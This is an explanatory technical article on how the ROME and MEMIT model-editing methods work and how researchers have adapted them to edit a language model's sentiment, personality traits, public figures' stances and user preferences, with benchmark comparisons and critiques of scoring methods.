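# Using ROME and MEMIT to edit a language model's personality and opinions

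## How do ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact?

Knowledge editing changes a trained language model's answer on a chosen point without retraining the whole model. It is usually used to update outdated facts, such as who holds an office after an election, because retraining costs too much for such a small correction. Two of the best-known methods came from one research group in 2022. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed with MEMIT, which changes thousands of facts at once. Both are locate-and-edit methods, which identify the layers that seem to hold a fact and rewrite the weights there using a closed-form formula, instead of adjusting them gradually as ordinary training does.

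Other researchers have since used ROME and MEMIT to edit things other than facts, such as a personality trait, a liking for some topic or a politician's stance. This is awkward because both methods accept only one kind of input, a fact written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays the sport of, basketball). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, so that the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". Every step of the edit depends on this form, and most of all on the subject.

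### The MLP block as a store

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues did most of their early work, has 48 of them; GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, has 28. Each layer holds two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector by itself. Both blocks add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place:

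h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector at the last token determines the next token's probabilities.

The MLP block contains two matrices. The first expands the incoming vector and passes it through a nonlinear function. The second, W, maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. Meng and colleagues interpret this second step as a lookup, in which the vector that enters W is a key and the vector that comes out is the value stored for that key. The view of a matrix as an associative memory dates from the 1970s. It assumes that training has left W as the best least-squares fit to some large set of key-value pairs, so that W times each old key is as close as possible to its value. Nobody knows the pairs, but the formula below works without them.

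*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the evidence that MLP layers store facts. It also reports a dissenting argument that MLP neurons may show patterns a linguist can interpret without "storing" knowledge in any ordinary sense. This doubt matters little to someone who only needs the edits to work, but it matters more when someone takes a successful edit as proof of where a fact was stored.

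### Causal tracing

A model has dozens of MLP blocks, so the editor has to choose one to change. Meng and colleagues devised causal tracing to make this choice. It runs the same prompt through the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter records every hidden vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") as they enter the network. The probability of "Seattle" drops.
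3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but at a single token and a single layer the experimenter puts the clean vector back and lets the computation continue. If "Seattle" recovers, that one vector carried information that mattered for the answer.

They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single vector recovered much of that loss in two regions. One was the top layers at the prompt's last token, as expected, since the model is about to produce the answer there. The other, the middle layers at the subject's last token, was the discovery. Restoring one vector there at layer 15 recovered an average of 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost.

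Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks separately to see which was responsible. At the subject's last token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. When they froze the MLP blocks at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the early layers no longer recovered the answer. Freezing attention had no comparable effect.

From this, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" draws the localized factual association hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, middle-layer MLP blocks take in an encoding of the subject and output properties of that subject. These outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, which justifies editing a single layer.

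Some details in the same paper's appendix fit this account less well. Restoring the output of a single MLP block had a negligible effect, so the 6.6 points come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together. According to the paper, this suggests that the decisive information accumulates across layers. Individual facts also differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", the first word of the name rather than the last. In a prompt about the instrument a musician plays, no MLP site within the subject's name stood out. All 1,000 prompts were factual statements, so the traces provide no direct evidence about attitudes or traits.

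Tracing is also a loose guide to where an edit works best. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best at layer 18 and the subject's last token, within the region that tracing had identified. But *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of network, cites later work by Hase and colleagues showing that edits do not necessarily perform best in the places such techniques identify. Both findings can be true, because tracing may identify a broad region that is right on average but fail to rank the layers within it.

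### ROME, step by step

Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME needs a key, a value and one change to W.

To compute the **key, k∗**, ROME runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and records the vector that enters W at the subject's last token. Since that vector varies with the words before it, ROME averages it over about twenty random beginnings. Meng and colleagues found that without the averaging, their combined score (defined below) fell from 89.2 to 86.1. The relation, "is in downtown", does not affect the key, because the model processes text from left to right and the vector at "Needle" cannot depend on later words.

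Next, the editor looks for the value **v∗**, a vector that would make the model continue with "Paris" if W returned it for this key. Gradient descent finds it in at most twenty steps by adjusting a trial vector z while the weights stay fixed. It minimises the negative log-probability of "Paris" after the prompt, averaged over the random beginnings, plus a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is there because a value strong enough to change one property can also change others, which Meng and colleagues call essence drift. For example, after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one generated text described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

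**The insertion.** ROME then replaces W with

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Here Wk∗ is the value that the old matrix returns for the key, so v∗ − Wk∗ is the difference between the new value and the old one. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. C, whose inverse is C⁻¹, is the uncentred covariance of the keys, a table that records how strongly each pair of entries in a key is active together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, using every token and not only names. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′ returns exactly v∗ for the key k∗. When W′ is multiplied by k∗, the denominator cancels, leaving Wk∗ + (v∗ − Wk∗) = v∗. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column times one row.

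The formula comes from a textbook problem, least squares with one equality constraint. Let K hold the unknown old keys and V their values. ROME wants the matrix W′ that keeps W′K as close as possible to V while meeting the condition W′k∗ = v∗ exactly. The old matrix satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The new one satisfies W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ, where Λ is a vector of multipliers that enforces the condition. Subtract the first equation from the second and VKᵀ drops out:

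(W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ

The editor therefore needs only C, not the stored pairs. A sample of ordinary text is enough to estimate C up to a scale factor, which cancels in the final formula.

For a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that W maps each key to itself, and let k∗ = (1, 0) and v∗ = (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). C⁻¹k∗ is (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. The change is the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0), which gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to the identity gives W′ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1) because it is orthogonal to k∗. The output for a key that overlaps with k∗ would shift in proportion to the overlap.

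C matters when real keys cluster. Suppose the two entries tend to be active together, so that C has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and keys near (1, 1) are common. The row in the update becomes (1, −0.5) instead of (1, 0). The edited key still returns exactly (0, 1), but the output for the common key (1, 1) changes only half as much as it would if C were the identity. However, the output for the rarer key (0, 1), which the edit would otherwise have left unchanged, now changes too. ROME therefore shifts side effects toward the keys where sampled text suggests they will matter least.

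An edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one workstation graphics card. Each edit works in only one direction. Changing the model's answer to "Seattle's iconic landmark" does not change its answer when a prompt names the landmark and asks for the city, so changing both takes two edits.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME's constraint has room for one new pair. MEMIT drops the constraint and adds the new pairs to the least-squares problem, next to the old ones. If K₁ holds the new keys as columns, M₁ the new values, and R = M₁ − WK₁ the gaps, the solution of Meng and colleagues for a single layer is

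Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the change to W, and C₀ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a weight λ. A large λ protects existing behaviour and weakens the new facts, and a small λ does the reverse; for GPT-J they chose 15,000.

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), both methods aim to preserve old associations while memorising new ones, but ROME imposes the new fact as an equality and MEMIT only as a least-squares target. In the toy case, where W is the identity, the key is (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 1), setting C₀ to the identity as well makes the key return (0.5, 0.5) under MEMIT's formula, halfway between the old value and the new. The softer target lets thousands of requests share one matrix, but some of the returned values may fall short of those requested. Two requests about the same subject are especially difficult because they have the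 same key, so the solution is a compromise between their values.

MEMIT also differs from ROME in spreading each edit across several layers. Causal tracing in GPT-J had implicated a range of MLP blocks, so Meng and colleagues edit all of layers 3 to 8. For each fact, they first use gradient descent to find the vector that the residual stream would need at layer 8, at the subject's last token, for the model to produce the new object. Together, the six updates must close the difference between that vector and the current one. The update to layer 3 is meant to close one sixth of it. They then run the model again, because changing one layer alters the keys of every later one, and update layer 4 to close one fifth of what remains, layer 5 to close one quarter, and so on, until the update to layer 8 is meant to close the rest. If each update closes its intended share, all six layers contribute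 equally. This works because the residual stream is a sum, so six small additions can have the same effect as one large one.

MEMIT spreads each edit across several layers because of earlier evidence that edits are more robust when the weights change less. In the MEMIT paper's own comparison, editing more layers raised success on both the edited prompts and reworded versions of them, and disturbed neighbouring facts less. Editing late MLP layers or attention blocks worked considerably worse.

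### r-ROME: a repair to the code

The published ROME formula and the published ROME code turned out to differ. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, were looking for the cause of "disabling edits", single edits after which a model can do little but repeat a word. They found nothing wrong in the mathematics. In the code, however, two versions of the key appeared in one equation: the averaged key, taken over many random beginnings, and the plain key from the bare prompt. Writing k̄ for the averaged key and k for the plain one, the code computed

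(v∗ − Wk)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k)

The denominator is now computed from two different vectors. When they have little in common, the denominator can be close to zero, and dividing by it makes the update very large. Gupta and colleagues found a separate cluster of edits in GPT-J with unusually large updates.

Their fix, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere, as the paper described. This made the updates orders of magnitude smaller. Over 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, success on the edited prompt fell slightly, from 99.92% to 99.74%, while success on reworded prompts rose from 96.29% to 99.09%. The gain was much larger when all 5,000 edits were made to one model in sequence. After the last edit, the model preferred the new answer in 97.92% of cases with r-ROME, compared with 62.43% with the original code. Gupta and colleagues add that downstream performance still declines as edits accumulate,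 which they regard as a limit of ROME itself.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) tested this repair, using averaged keys throughout, on the facts that had made models collapse. The models stayed stable, but they often failed to produce the new fact. The edit was stored under the averaged key, while a bare prompt produces the plain key, which is very different for these facts. Adding random text before the test prompt raised success on the edited question to 100% in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but success on reworded questions was still only 17% and 33%. A prompt that begins with its subject can therefore behave differently from the same words in the middle of a text.

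### What counts as a good edit

In *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) set out the standard criteria for judging an edit and note that the literature uses several names for each. Edit success, also called efficacy or reliability, measures whether the model gives the new answer to the exact question used in the edit. Generalisation measures whether it also does so when the question is reworded or asked indirectly. Locality, or specificity, measures whether answers that should have stayed the same did.

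Papers that report success, generalisation and locality don't always measure them the same way. On CounterFact, the dataset of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the true one, even if the model would output neither. Generalisation is the same comparison on paraphrases. Locality is tested on related subjects that share the original property, such as the Louvre when the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, and the true answer must still be more probable than the new one. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one of them pulls it down sharply.

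Zhang and colleagues object that a higher probability for the new object doesn't guarantee that the model will give it as the answer, so on factual questions they count an edit as successful only if the new object is the model's top prediction. They also include paraphrases when measuring edit success. They measure locality as the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers as it did before, including questions about other properties of the edited subject. This is a harder test for ROME than asking about neighbouring subjects, because every property of a subject depends on the same key.

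The fluency score measures repetition in generated text. It takes the frequencies f₂ of word pairs and f₃ of word triples and computes a weighted entropy:

−(⅔ Σ f₂ log₂ f₂ + 4⁄3 Σ f₃ log₂ f₃)

A text that only repeats "baseball" has a fluency score of zero, because it contains only one distinct word pair and one distinct triple. A hundred words without any repeated pair would score about 13. Published scores for healthy models are near 620, so they evidently include a scale factor, and a score is meaningful only when compared with the unedited model's. Nonsense can also score well if its wording is varied. When Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare texts, they rated ROME's as somewhat less fluent than those from a constrained form of fine-tuning, although the two methods had nearly identical fluency scores.

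### How well it works on facts

On the facts for which they were designed, both methods hit the target almost every time. The figures below are percentages except for fluency.

| Study and model | Edits | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (ROME paper), GPT-2 XL | none | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 626.6 |
| | ROME, one at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 621.9 |
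| Meng and colleagues (MEMIT paper), GPT-J | none | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| | MEMIT, 10,000 together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |
| | ROME, 10,000 in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-chat | ROME | 98.6 | within edit success | 52.0 | 584.0 |
| | MEMIT | 98.1 | within edit success | 46.6 | 576.0 |

In the locality column, unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the true answer about neighbouring subjects only 78.1% of the time, so ROME's 75.4% is a loss of under three points. After 10,000 sequential ROME edits made with the original code, the model scored at chance level on each test. For small batches, Meng and colleagues found the order reversed, with ROME generalizing to paraphrases better than MEMIT, which they attributed to ROME's strict equality constraint.

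The figures from Zhang and colleagues come from a chat model and a dataset of counterfactual statements about popular Wikipedia subjects. Across their four factual datasets, edit success was 96% to 99% for ROME and 94% to 98% for MEMIT, so the original claim of near-certain success held for a newer model and a stricter count. Locality held up much less well. On the counterfactual set, about half of the answers that should have stayed the same changed, though the harsher test must explain part of the difference from the earlier figures. Fine-tuning a single MLP layer with a well-chosen training loss beat both methods on that set, with 100% success and 77% locality.

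Repeated edits are harder still. In *Navigating the Dual Facets*, Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) made 100 edits in a row to LLaMA-2-7B. The newest edit still worked about nine times in ten, but only 52% of all the edits lasted with ROME, and almost none with MEMIT.

Even a successful edit often doesn't extend beyond the wording used to make it. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model follows a changed fact through to its consequences, such as a new first lady after a change of president, or recognises the subject under another name. They call this portability, and ROME and MEMIT both scored between 53% and 59% on the three datasets where they measured it.

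## How is a trait, a sentiment or a stance put into a form these methods accept?

ROME and MEMIT need a subject, a prompt and a new object. These are easy to supply for a fact, for example "France", "The capital of France is" and "Marseille". An instruction such as "be more anxious" contains none of them, so the methods have no subject from which to compute a key and no next word to target.

*Everything is Editable* (2024) tests how much ROME and MEMIT depend on the subject by comparing edits that use the subject's last token with edits that use the last token of the whole question. On the KEBench benchmark, using the question's last token instead cut ROME's accuracy from 77.9% to 44.1% on the edited question and from 68.4% to 23.6% on paraphrases. It also halved MEMIT's accuracy on the edited question. Anyone editing an attitude therefore has to decide first what its subject is, and researchers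 have done this in four ways.

### The topic as subject

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvSent, a dataset for making a chatbot speak well or badly of a given topic. One request reads "Topic: singing in the shower. Sentiment: positive". After the edit, the model should sound positive when asked "How do you feel about singing in the shower?" and respond as before on every other topic. The dataset has 15,989 topics, mostly named entities, plus noun phrases such as "ghost hunting".

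The topic in a ConvSent request can naturally serve as the subject of an edit, but the request contains no answer to use as the target. Mitchell and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to test editors that learn to turn a description into behaviour. They left plain fine-tuning out of the comparison because it had no label to train on, and they did not test ROME or MEMIT. To use either method, someone would have to replace "positive" with actual target words, such as "I love singing in the shower". These could come from ConvSent itself, which includes responses of both sentiments for each topic. Later work, including *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), reports ConvSent scores for MEMIT.

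In *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept the topics but replaced the two sentiments with neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness, three of the Big Five personality traits that are standard in psychology. Their benchmark, PersonalityEdit, has 2,000 topics, with opinions written by GPT-4 to suit each trait. For neuroticism and the French town of Arras, one opinion begins: "Arras might be beautiful, but sometimes even beautiful places don't manage to bring happiness". The opinions average 42 tokens. A ROME edit toward the Arras opinion would have to make the whole passage likely by changing a single value vector at "Arras". Mao and colleagues did not try ROME or MEMIT either.

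### The first person as subject

In *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the model itself the subject of the edited statements. Their method, PALETTE, uses r-ROME to edit 12 statements for each trait. The statements come from an online questionnaire based on the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people along four either-or dimensions, such as Thinking versus Feeling.

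In one edit for Thinking, the prompt is a question about whether emotionally resonating things or factual arguments persuade you more, followed by the start of an answer, "I usually feel more persuaded by". The subject is "I" and the new object is "factual".

This closely resembles a factual edit, in which one word changes at the end of a sentence, except that both options already appear in the prompt and the edit only has to change which one the model chooses. Some target words also mean little by themselves, such as "sticking" in one introversion edit, which refers to sticking with your existing circle of friends. "I" is also a less stable subject than "France". Since the model processes text from left to right, the vector at "I" can carry information about the question before it, so 12 edits with the same subject may have 12 different keys. At least one edit, a request for Feeling, instead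 uses "facts" as its subject and "people" as its new object, although its prompt is still in the first person.

### A public figure as subject

*Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces subject, relation and object with figure, issue and opinion. One request starts from the question "What is Donald Trump's opinion on 'Higher taxes on the wealthy'?" His recorded stance is that he opposes them, and the edit aims to change this to "Donald Trump supports 'Higher taxes on the wealthy'".

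Cao and colleagues built their benchmark, FOE, from OnTheIssues, a website that documents the positions of American public figures. FOE has 2,178 such records for 261 people. The team removed stances that the tested models could not recall, so each edit reverses a stance the model could already recall correctly.

A named person's stance can be written as an edit request with little loss of meaning, because it is a checkable fact about that person. The difficulty is that unedited models tend to support a statement of that stance with speeches, votes or press reports, and the edit request contains no replacements for these.

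### A preference stored as a fact

The fourth encoding is for personalisation, which aims to make a model remember one user's tastes and needs. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user with a severe peanut allergy who wants recommendations for Thai restaurants. The edit request for this user has the subject "restaurants" and the target "peanut-free".

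This request no longer mentions the user. Taken literally, it is a claim about restaurants, and a question about cooking at home would not contain its subject. Huang and colleagues try to make such edits apply more broadly by adding clusters of related terms, such as "puppy" and "canine" alongside "dog".

Huang, Chen and Yen (2026), in *PersonaEdit*, convert a person's survey answers instead. A language model picks a subject out of each question, the rest of the question becomes the relation, and the person's answer becomes the object. One result is:

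- subject: "victim of a terrorist attack"
- relation: the remaining words, which ask how much "you" worry about this happening
- object: "Worry a little"

The split is grammatical rather than psychological. The worry belongs to the respondent, but the key comes from the thing the respondent worries about.

### Own opinion, reported opinion, trait

These encodings change different things, although all of them can be called "editing opinions" or "editing personality". A model gives its own opinion when it answers "What do you think of Coldplay?", but attributes an opinion to someone else when it describes a senator's position on gun control. A trait is broader than either because it affects how the model writes about anything, including its reply to someone who has just had a good day at work. An edit could make the model describe the senator's position wrongly without changing the model's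 own stated view on guns or its tone.

Topic edits change the model's own opinion on one topic at a time. This is true even of PersonalityEdit, despite its name, because Mao and colleagues count an edit as successful if the model shows the trait on the edited topic and its answers on other topics stay the same. A model that became anxious about everything would therefore be penalised, though most people would say that only such a model had acquired the trait.

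Edits to public figures reach attributed opinions. All of FOE's test questions concern what some figure thinks, and none concerns the model's own view.

After a preference edit, the model may state the preference either as a fact about the user or as its own. The dataset that Huang, Cui and colleagues built includes questions of the type "What's my hobby?", which call for a fact about the user. The terrorism question in *PersonaEdit* is addressed to "you", so the edited model gives the user's answer as if it were its own.

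Only the first-person encoding is meant to change a trait, and it does so indirectly. The edit changes a self-description, which is still an opinion the model expresses, but about itself. Hwang and colleagues hypothesize that changing the answers to a few such questions shifts the underlying personality dimension. They test this on replies to everyday remarks from a dataset of emotional conversations, which is a suitable test because the remarks are not questionnaire items.

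### "More introverted" as two edit requests

Suppose the goal is to make a model more introverted. PersonalityEdit covers extraversion but not introversion, so a topic edit has to be written from scratch. Its subject could be "Coldplay", its prompt "What do you think of Coldplay?" and its new text "I like them best alone, with headphones on". PALETTE already includes a first-person request for this trait. Its prompt offers a choice between solitary hobbies and group-based activities and ends with "When choosing how to spend my time, I prefer". The subject is "I" and the new object is "solitary".

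| Left unspecified | Topic edit ("Coldplay") | First-person edit ("I prefer") |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether anything should change for other bands, parties or colleagues | Whether a taste in hobbies should affect advice, stories or small talk |
| Intensity | Whether the model mildly likes headphones or dreads crowds | Whether "solitary" means a quiet evening or a hermit's life |
| Tone | Whether the reserve should show in the style as well as the content | Everything, since a chatty paragraph could follow the word "solitary" |
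| Other wordings | Every other way to sound introverted about Coldplay | Most of them; 11 more statements add 11 more target words |

Further optimisation can raise the probability that the model picks "solitary" from 60% to 99%, but it doesn't make the preference that word describes any stronger.

The wording of an edit also determines what the trait means. Another of PALETTE's introversion edits makes the model "daunted" by networking with strangers. Many psychologists would call that shyness or social anxiety, which introverts don't necessarily have.

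### Scoring an answer with no correct wording

Meng and colleagues could compare the probabilities of two objects for a fact, the new one and the true one, but an opinion has no single correct object. "I adore it" and "it's the best part of my morning" are both positive about singing in the shower, and an exact-match test would reject at least one of them.

Fixed answer options avoid the problem. *PersonaEdit*, by Huang and colleagues, checks whether the model's output matches the option the respondent chose. Where the options form a scale, it also measures how far off the model is, since a right-or-wrong score gives no credit for answering "worry a little" when the respondent chose "worry a lot". On these scaled questions, editing raised accuracy from 35.5% to 43.0%, but the distance error barely changed, from 1.073 to 1.067. Neither measure tests how the model would discuss the subject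 in its own words.

**Likelihood of prepared text.** Mitchell and colleagues score ConvSent edits with responses written in advance. Let l⁺ be the edited model's average log-probability per token on responses with the requested sentiment, l⁻ the same average for the opposite sentiment, and l⁺(base) the unedited model's value for l⁺. Then

edit success = σ(l⁺ − l⁻) × min(1, exp(l⁺ − l⁺(base)))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both kinds of response are equally likely under the edited model, the first factor is 0.5. For it to reach 0.95, tokens in the right responses must be on average about 19 times as probable as tokens in the wrong ones. The second factor lowers the score if the edit made suitable responses less probable, as would happen if the model drifted off topic.

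This score has a weakness, because it depends entirely on text from another source and doesn't measure what the edited model writes. In tests by Mao and colleagues, SERAC, an editor proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, had the best likelihood score of any method on GPT-J but failed to generate fluent text. Mao and colleagues concluded that such scores may not be reliable for edited opinions.

**Trained classifiers.** Mao and colleagues also score generated text with RoBERTa, a small language model they trained to recognise the three traits. They report how often it finds the target trait and how much closer the text moved to that trait after the edit. This measures the edited model's own output, but GPT-4 wrote the classifier's training examples, and the same classifier filtered the benchmark data before it scored the results. A high score may mean only that the text resembles the way GPT-4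 portrays a neurotic person. Scores also depend on which outputs are included. For one editor, MEND, Mao and colleagues removed incoherent outputs before scoring, so its scores cover only the edits that left the model able to write coherently.

**A language model as judge** is the most flexible option, but the scores depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Mao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 5 how well an opinion fits a list of adjectives such as "nervous" and "irritable", and took the difference between the ratings before and after the edit. Hwang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o divide 100% between two opposite traits. A reply that is both warm and logical may get the same 50–50 split as a reply that is neither, and a model can score higher on Thinking just by sounding less friendly. The unedited Qwen model's published scores for extraversion and introversion, 0.410 and 0.560,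 don't add up to 1, so either the scores came from separate runs that differed or the judge's percentages did not always sum to 100. Hwang and colleagues checked the judge against human annotators, who agreed with one another reasonably well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the annotators compared pairs of replies, so this check supports the direction of a change in the judge's scores more than its size.

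For preferences, Huang, Cui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether a response acknowledges, reflects or shows awareness of what the user likes. This test is lenient, since a response could mention a peanut allergy, recommend a dish with peanuts and still pass.

Cao and colleagues used a stricter scale for FOE. GPT-4.1 gives 0 if the answer lacks the target stance, 1 if it states the stance without sound evidence, and 2 if consistent evidence follows. The score must not depend on whether any of it is true, because the target is usually false by design. An average of 1 is ambiguous, since it could come from a model that always scores 1 or from one that scores 0 half the time and 2 the other half. Some of the team checked answers from 200 edits by hand, and for ROME they agreed with GPT-4.1 every time. It is much easier to judge whether an answer states a given stance than how introverted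 it sounds.

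## Can they change the feeling a model expresses about a named topic?

Most of the evidence comes from ConvSent, a dataset in which each request names a topic and the sentiment a model should express about it. Mitchell and colleagues included questions about the topic, which the edit should affect, and questions about unrelated topics, which it should not, but no borderline cases. For an edit to make a model express dislike of bananas, the tests include "What do you think of bananas?" but nothing about banana bread. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how far a new attitude extends to related topics.

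To score the edits, Mitchell and colleagues had BlenderBot, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, write ten positive and ten negative responses about each topic. Because the chatbot did not reliably produce the sentiment they asked for, they relabelled its responses with a separate classifier. The success score multiplies the edited model's preference for the requested sentiment by a factor that penalises edits for making suitable responses less probable.

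An editor therefore has to beat 0.5, the score of a model with no preference. On a 90-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, three of the four editors in the original tests scored between 0.494 and 0.506, which Mitchell and colleagues regard as no better than chance. The fourth, their own SERAC, scored 0.991. SERAC stores each request in a memory and sends any question about a stored topic to a second model, which they trained to answer as requested. The original model's weights don't change. In one of their examples, the chatbot expressed distrust of vaccines before the edit and afterward claimed to have been vaccinating its children since they were little.

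SERAC's result shows that software can switch a chatbot's sentiment about one topic on request, but not that changing a single matrix can do so.

### The same model on facts and on sentiment

Zhang and colleagues ran ROME and MEMIT on 800 ConvSent test topics, using Llama-2-7B-chat, the same model as in their factual tests. ROME scored 45.79% and MEMIT 44.75%, far below the 94% to 99% that the two methods scored on facts. The table compares all eight methods on ConvSent and on the set of counterfactual statements.

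| Method | How it works | Facts | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | Memory plus a second, smaller model | 99.99 | 62.75 |
| ICE | Puts the new statement in the prompt | 69.83 | 52.78 |
| MEND | A trained network predicts the weight change | 80.03 | 50.76 |
| FT-L | Fine-tunes one MLP layer | 45.15 | 49.50 |
| FT-M | Fine-tunes the same layer with a better loss | 100.00 | 46.10 |
| ROME | Rank-one update to one layer | 98.57 | 45.79 |
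| AdaLoRA | Fine-tunes small added matrices | 100.00 | 44.89 |
| MEMIT | Updates spread over several layers | 98.05 | 44.75 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot change a model's sentiment well, since none of them reached 65%. This seems right as a summary of the scores. ROME's 45.79% is an average of the likelihood score, whereas the figures for facts are shares of correct answers, so it doesn't mean that ROME changed the model's attitude on 46% of the topics. An editor that did nothing would probably score near 50%, but the results include no row for the unedited model, so the exact starting point is uncertain.

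The ranking is also odd. The four weight-changing methods that did best on facts have the four lowest sentiment scores, while FT-L, which did worst on facts, scored higher than all four. FT-L may have barely changed the model and so stayed near the starting point, while the stronger methods may have changed it in a way that made BlenderBot's prepared responses less probable. The second factor in the score would then pull their scores below 50%. Even a small drop in probability would be enough. A model with no preference between positive and negative responses would score about 45.8% if the suitable responses became 8% less probable per token.

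ROME and MEMIT had no measurable effect on answers about other topics. Both had a divergence from the original model of 0.00, compared with 49.73 for ICE (lower is better). One would expect this locality result from an update tied to the topic's name, but also from one that did very little, so it doesn't show which happened.

### Why a low likelihood score may not mean failure

The ConvSent score averages over every token in a response, although only a few tokens may carry the sentiment. Suppose a positive and a negative response are each 20 tokens long and differ in just two words. An edit makes each positive word 20 times as probable as its negative counterpart and changes nothing else. Most people would call this a strong edit, but the average difference in log-probability is 2 × ln 20 / 20, or about 0.3, and the sentiment part of the score is only 0.57.

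SERAC's 0.991 corresponds to a much larger gap, with tokens in the right responses on average about 110 times as probable as tokens in the wrong ones. Training helps explain this, because Mitchell and colleagues trained SERAC on ConvSent to make responses with the right sentiment more probable and others less probable, which is very close to what the score measures. ROME and MEMIT have no such training stage. But MEND had the same training and still scored 0.494, so training can't be the whole explanation.

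The prepared responses are also a poor match for newer models. BlenderBot generated them in a short, chatty style, such as "i love bananas! they're one of my favorite foods", and a Llama chat model would rarely phrase an opinion that way. Even SERAC's score fell from 0.991 on BlenderBot to 62.75% on Llama-2-7B-chat.

PersonalityEdit, the benchmark that replaces positive and negative sentiment with neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness, gives a direct example of how likelihood scores can mislead. Mao and colleagues tested MEND, SERAC, IKE and a plain instruction in the prompt on it, but not ROME or MEMIT. IKE is a form of in-context editing that puts worked examples in the prompt, so like the plain instruction, it leaves the weights unchanged.

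The benchmark's topics are fairly well known because GPT-4 had to write informed opinions about them. Each topic has nine opinions, three for each trait. To keep the traits from being reduced to positive or negative sentiment, Mao and colleagues based the opinions on narrower facets, such as anxiety and depression for neuroticism, or excitement-seeking and gregariousness for extraversion. They tested the editors on 200 topics kept out of the training data.

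These are the results for Llama-2-7B-chat. The likelihood score works as it does on ConvSent. The last column is the share of generated answers in which a trained classifier found the target trait.

| Method | Likelihood score | Target trait in generated text |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 51.74 | No score, because the text was not fluent |
| MEND | 48.61 | 29.82% |
| IKE | 45.75 | 72.00% |
| Plain instruction | 35.33 | 68.50% |

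MEND scores higher than in-context editing on likelihood, but in-context editing worked best when a classifier judged the text the model wrote, beating MEND by 42 points. The classifier chooses among three traits, so if each trait was the target equally often, a model that ignored every request would match the target a third of the time. MEND's 29.82% is slightly below that, even with its incoherent answers left out, so its edits had no visible effect on the trait.

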